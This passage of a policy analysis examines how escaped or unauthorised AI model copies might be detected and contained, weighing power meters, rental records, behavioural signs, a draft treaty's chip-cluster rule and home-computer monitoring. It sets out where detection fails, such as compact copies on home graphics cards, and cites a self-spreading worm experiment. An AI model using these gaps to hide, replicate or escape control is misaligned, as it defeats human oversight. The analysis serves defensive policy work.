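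Power meters are much better at finding training. In a large training run, thousands of chips work through a batch of data together and then exchange results before starting the next, so the whole site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training made a data centre's power use jump by tens of megawatts in an instant. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks this rhythm. In simulations where the operator declared training runs as inference but did not otherwise try to hide them, the detector caught at least 96% of them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needs only a meter for the whole site that takes two readings a second.

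A running copy has no such rhythm, whatever its size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that chips serving different conversations do not need to keep in step. An unauthorised copy of K3 in a data centre therefore looks the same on a power meter as any other model answering questions. The method could help enforce a training cap, but it would not help much in finding copies.

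The owner of a machine is best placed to notice how its processors are being used. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B fills more than half the memory of a 24 GB card, so a home user may find that games run badly and the fan is always on, but many would not know why. A company with eight B300s has more reason to investigate, since those chips rent for about $87 an hour and a copy of K3 would leave little room for anything else on them. Companies with such expensive hardware also usually employ someone to keep it busy with the right work.

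### Rental accounts

Renting hardware leaves an account, a payment record and a log of machine use. The minimum hardware for K3 rents for about $63,000 a month, and relatively few companies offer groups of the newest chips. A provider is likely to ask questions of a new customer spending that much. Running a compact copy on a rented RTX 3090 costs $124 a month, about what a student might spend on a project. The best dense model under MIRI's cap costs just under $1,000 a month to run.

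*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 experts in security, intelligence and AI to examine how outsiders could detect AI systems that have escaped human control. It rates 12 kinds of evidence by how useful each would be and how easily an observer could get it. Unexpected connections or replication across cloud infrastructure would be very useful evidence, but outsiders have little chance of seeing it, while regulators with access to providers' records would have a good chance. Billing anomalies and patterns in computing purchases could also help, though no institution now combines these sources to look for uncontrolled AI.

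How easily copies are found depends on the total size of the group as well as the size of each copy. With the batching described earlier, a thousand instances of K3 would need about eighteen installations of sixteen chips each, while a thousand instances of a compact model could be spread over a thousand home cards. If each site has a 1% chance of being discovered in a given month, a defender has a 17% chance of finding at least one of the K3 installations that month and is almost certain to find at least one of the home cards.

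So people would probably learn of the compact model's spread sooner, but they would find only about ten of its thousand cards in that month. Removing it from the rest would be slow because there is no central point to switch off, whereas shutting down eighteen installations is manageable once someone has found them.

### What a copy does

Behavioural signs of a copy are harder to link to model size. Bollinger and colleagues report that the two signs their experts trusted most were doing far more than a task requires and using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. They give little weight to constant, inhumanly fast activity, since other software works that way too.

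A capped model might do worse on these tests than a stronger one. It would probably make more mistakes that attract attention, such as failed logins and clumsy messages. It would also need more processor time for each difficult task. The best dense model under MIRI's cap may need 14 times as many tokens as one trained with ten times the compute, if the figures for science questions apply. These disadvantages come from being weaker, so a compact model as capable as a large one would not have them.

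Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to the companies that host models the most reliable signal, but its usefulness depends heavily on model size. They argue that the most capable models run at a small number of cloud providers, so an agent that depends on them must send its requests there. A compact copy running on a local machine sends no such requests. They accept that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines, and present this as a reason to start monitoring soon.

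Their framework is untested, because nobody has confirmed a real case of the kind it is meant to detect. Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm doesn't test it either. They made no attempt to hide the worm, so its spread doesn't show how long such a program could go unnoticed.

### The draft treaty's cluster rule

MIRI's draft requires governments to register and monitor only "covered chip clusters", which are groups of AI chips with more computing power or more memory than sixteen H100s. The thresholds are about 15,800 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,280 GB of memory.

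Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count as one group. Scher and colleagues chose a link speed faster than any normal home connection. They set the overall limit so that very few individuals would exceed it, since sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

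Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to move these groups into declared facilities and give the treaty's technical body a list of the chips, with their locations and serial numbers where available. They would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors could then watch how the chips are used.

The rule is meant for training, but it also applies to running K3. K3's weights alone take up 1,560 GB, which is over the memory limit. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s, which have twice the permitted capacity. At 4 bits, the best dense model trained under the cap takes up 46 GB, less than 4% of the memory limit. A copy could run legally on one unregistered H100, and Qwen3.6-27B could run on a gaming card.

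This supports the objection, but the rule misses far more than compact models. At 4 bits per parameter, 1,280 GB is enough for about 2.6 trillion parameters. GLM-5.2 (753 billion), DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion) and the 456-billion-parameter sparse model that might be the best design under the cap would all fit. Of the models discussed here, only K3 and its successor K3.1 Pro are too big to run at full speed on an unmonitored group of chips, and even these could run there more slowly. The limit counts memory on AI chips, not ordinary system memory, so the home machine that ran a compressed K3 at four tokens per second would count as having only 64 GB.

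Without the treaty, nobody has to register a group of chips of any size, so a private server running K3 appears on no list. The treaty's cluster rule would make copies of K3 easier to find and leave compact copies about as hard to find as before. A cap could still make copies harder to find overall by shifting use toward compact models.

The rule would also help inspectors find smaller copies inside monitored facilities. The draft lets inspectors require operators to declare what their chips are doing, then rerun some of the declared work to check. An undeclared copy on one chip out of ten thousand would be easy to miss in a single inspection, but it would leave a gap in the operator's records. Inspectors would have no such records for a copy on a home computer.

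### How many machines could host a copy?

There is no public register of graphics cards in use, so the number of possible hosts can only be estimated roughly. Suppose that 150 million home computers have a separate graphics card and that 2% of those cards have at least 24 GB of memory, roughly the share that surveys of gamers' computers suggest. Then three million home computers could run Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits. Suppose also that ten million data-centre AI chips are in use and that half are recent enough for a group of sixteen to run K3.

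The last column assumes that the treaty works well and brings 95% of data-centre chips into monitored facilities.

| Model | Possible hosts now | Unmonitored hosts under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, at 4 bits | 13 million cards and chips | 3.5 million |
| 91 billion parameters, at 4 bits | 10 million chips | 500,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 310,000 groups of sixteen chips | almost none |

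Any of these inputs could be wrong by a factor of two or three. The table also leaves out computers with several graphics cards and machines such as the DGX Spark, whose large shared memory could hold the 91-billion-parameter model. But the differences between the rows are large enough to remain despite such errors. Home cards add less than a third to the number of devices that can run a compact model today, but under the treaty they would make up most of the unmonitored devices that could run one.

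Few of these machines are open to attack. Home computers are usually behind a router that blocks incoming connections, and their owners switch them off. Air and colleagues concede that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs. If one in a thousand of the three million home machines were reachable and badly protected, a spreading copy could find up to 3,000 hosts. That fraction is a guess, and the number of hosts changes in proportion to it.

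The number of suitable machines is growing. Import AI (October 2025) described prototype malware that ran a language model on the victim's own computer and worked only on high-end workstations and a new class of PCs with built-in AI chips. Rising memory prices have slowed sales of these machines in 2026, but smaller models need less memory, so more existing machines can run them.

Counting GPUs also understates how far a copy could reach, because machines without a GPU can use a model running on a machine that has one, as in the worm experiment. But a defender who finds and disconnects the GPU machine also disables the machines that rely on it, unless they can reach another GPU machine. The number of suitable GPUs is still a useful guide, then, to how many places defenders would have to clean up.

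### What could governments do about compact copies?

Scher and colleagues suggest that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100s. The table shows the largest model that would fit under various memory limits at 4 bits per parameter, excluding the cache.

| Limit | Memory | Largest model below the limit | Approximate hardware price in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen H100s | 1,280 GB | 2.6 trillion parameters | $500,000 |
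| Eight H100s | 640 GB | 1.3 trillion | $250,000 |
| One H100 | 80 GB | 160 billion | $31,000 |
| One RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 64 billion | under $2,500 |

Halving the limit from sixteen to eight would bring DeepSeek V4 Pro under the rule but not GLM-5.2. It would burden few people, since few own that much hardware, but it would not cover compact copies. To cover the best dense model under the cap, governments would have to register groups of chips with less memory than a single H100, and to cover Qwen3.6-27B, they would have to register gaming cards. Enforcement would fail well before the limit got that low. Scher and colleagues think groups of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

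Under the draft, governments would also make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. An RTX 5090 has much less computing power than that. However, the draft's definition of an AI chip can include hardware that people repurpose for AI, and the exact boundary is left to a later annex, so negotiators could include gaming cards. Governments would then have to track millions of sales a year to people who mostly want the cards for games.

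Cloud companies could verify who rents their chips and report suspicious use. This would be fairly cheap for large customers, whom the companies often know already. If checks were required only for customers spending at least $10,000 a month, they would cover a copy of K3 but neither of the two smaller models. Covering a compact copy would require checking people who spend $4 a day, including those who rent a card from another individual through an online marketplace. That would deter some students and hobbyists and mean collecting a lot of personal data.

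Even universal identity checks would work only on rented hardware. They would be most effective against a copy acting without human help, because all the models in AISI's tests failed a simple identity check. A person who opened an account for a copy would pass, but the provider could then give that person's name to the police.

A chip could in principle refuse to run any model that lacks a valid digital signature from a regulator. Where this worked, it would stop unapproved copies of every size. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls secure enough for a treaty would take two to five years to develop. They think technicians could fit them to existing data-centre chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Those estimates are for checking how chips are used in general. Approving individual models would be harder, because people constantly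 make new versions by fine-tuning and compressing them.

Nobody could recall the millions of gaming cards already in homes, so the controls would reach home computers only as owners replaced their cards. The controls would also end people's freedom to run their own models on their own machines, a serious loss especially for researchers and small companies.

Simpler hardware limits don't solve the problem. The draft would let inspectors connect chips with slow cables so that the chips can run models but not train them. This helps enforce a training cap, but it doesn't prevent anyone from running copies of a model on those chips.

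**Duties on inference.** Governments could require companies that run models to monitor for dangerous uses and for customers that appear to be uncontrolled copies. Many AI companies already monitor requests for help with biological weapons, so they already bear part of the cost. The requirement would cover hosted models, including those behind the small text-based agents described above, but a copy running its own weights on its own machine would have no provider to monitor it.

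Aguirre's limit on how fast an AI system may run is 10^20 operations per second, about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s at full use. It might restrain a very large AI system, but a single copy of any current model runs far below it.

Scher and colleagues think inference is much harder to check than training, because an inspector has to judge what an existing model is doing, not just whether someone is making a new one. This is one of their main reasons for wanting a cap soon. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, they argue, governments have to control inference as well, which requires much more intrusive rules.

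**Monitoring home computers** is the only one of these measures that would directly reach a compact copy on an existing home machine. Scher and colleagues reject it, doubting that it could work and calling it "certainly not morally desirable" even if it could.

A rough calculation supports their doubts. Suppose 1,000 of the three million suitable home computers held a copy, and a detector were as accurate as the one for training runs, finding 96% of copies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would find 960 copies and wrongly flag about 30,000 other computers, so only one alarm in 32 would be correct. The real proportion would probably be lower, because many people run language models at home for legitimate reasons and their computers would look much the same to the detector. Investigators would have to search tens of thousands of innocent people's computers, and any government could use the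 detection software to watch its citizens.

Owners and manufacturers can also protect machines so that fewer of them could host a copy. Anthropic recommended strengthening systems to make it harder for AI agents to spread, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Guan and colleagues suggest isolating machines on a network more strictly and using an AI agent like theirs to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does.

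Device makers, companies and home users bear the cost of better protection, and some cheap devices never receive updates. Better protection also doesn't stop a person from running a copy on their own computer. But it works against both large and small models, and it doesn't require a register of chips. If it cut the share of vulnerable home machines from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, the 3,000 possible hosts in the earlier example would fall to 300.
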